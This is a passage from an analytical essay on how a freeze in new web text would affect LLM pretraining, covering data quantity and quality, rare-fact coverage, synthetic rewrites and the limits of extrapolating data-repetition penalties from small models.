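None of these experiments tests knowledge of new programming libraries. The effect should be stronger there than for general prose, because a model can't reliably guess the name of a function added after its training text ends. It would need the documentation in its context, and that documentation might not exist if people had stopped writing.

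The missing text would be small in volume. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) describes updating existing models with later web pages and testing them on questions generated from each day's news. Its two training sets, drawn mostly from crawls between March 2024 and June 2025, have 6 billion and 40 billion tokens. Even the larger is about 0.1% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's token count, and some of it is older text that the crawler collected again. Removing that much text would barely change a scaling-law calculation, but a model would lose its main source of knowledge about those months.

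### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation treats all tokens as equally useful, but developers with more text can also choose better text. Longpre and colleagues found that removing the worst 9% of C4 raised average scores on question answering by 2.5%, even though it left less text. They also found that removing books, 7% of the Pile, lowered average scores by 2.7%, while removing code, 19% of the Pile, lowered them by only 0.1%. The loss from a freeze would therefore depend on which text developers went without, as well as how much.

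**Rare facts.** Average loss hides what happens to information that few pages contain. Suppose GPT-3's 300 billion tokens were a random sample of Llama 3's 15.6 trillion. The chance that all k mentions of a fact fall outside the sample is

(1 − 1/52)^k

A fact with 10 mentions in the full corpus would be missing from the sample 82% of the time, and one with 100 mentions 14% of the time. Training on the sample for more epochs would not recover missing facts. In the 2024 scenario, where the sample is 15 of 33 trillion tokens, a fact with five mentions would be missing only 5% of the time. In practice, mentions cluster on copied pages and related sites, so facts would be missing more often than these estimates in both cases.

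Training on synthetic rewrites of human text would probably have reduced the extra loss. The best rewriting method that Kim and colleagues tested helped as much as having 1.8 times as much unique text. If that gain held at 300 billion tokens and added to the benefit of strong weight decay, the extra loss would fall from 0.073 to 0.049 nats and the compute factor from 45 to 16. Both conditions are doubtful, and the freeze would also have weakened the model doing the rewriting.

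**Later training stages.** Post-training can greatly raise benchmark scores without lowering the loss on web text, so a frozen model might have performed closer to Llama 3 in use than one would expect from the estimated loss. But it could also have gained less from reinforcement learning because it started out weaker. No experiment shows which effect would be larger.

**Extrapolation from small models.** Lovelace and colleagues fitted the penalty using runs that repeated data, with at most 500 million parameters and 800 million unique tokens. The six-epoch run in the table has about 350 times as many of each. Its ratio of parameters to unique tokens is well within the range they tested, which would make the extrapolation fairly safe if the ratio were all that mattered.

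Their four-coefficient formula suggests that scale matters too. With strong weight decay, it lowers the estimated extra loss in the 2020 scenario from 0.073 to 0.054 nats, and the best run trains about 265 billion parameters for seven epochs. With ordinary weight decay, it predicts that the six-epoch run would overfit by about 1 nat, while the one-coefficient formula predicts 0.07. Both versions fit the small models well, but Lovelace and colleagues say they can't confirm that their exponents hold at frontier scale.
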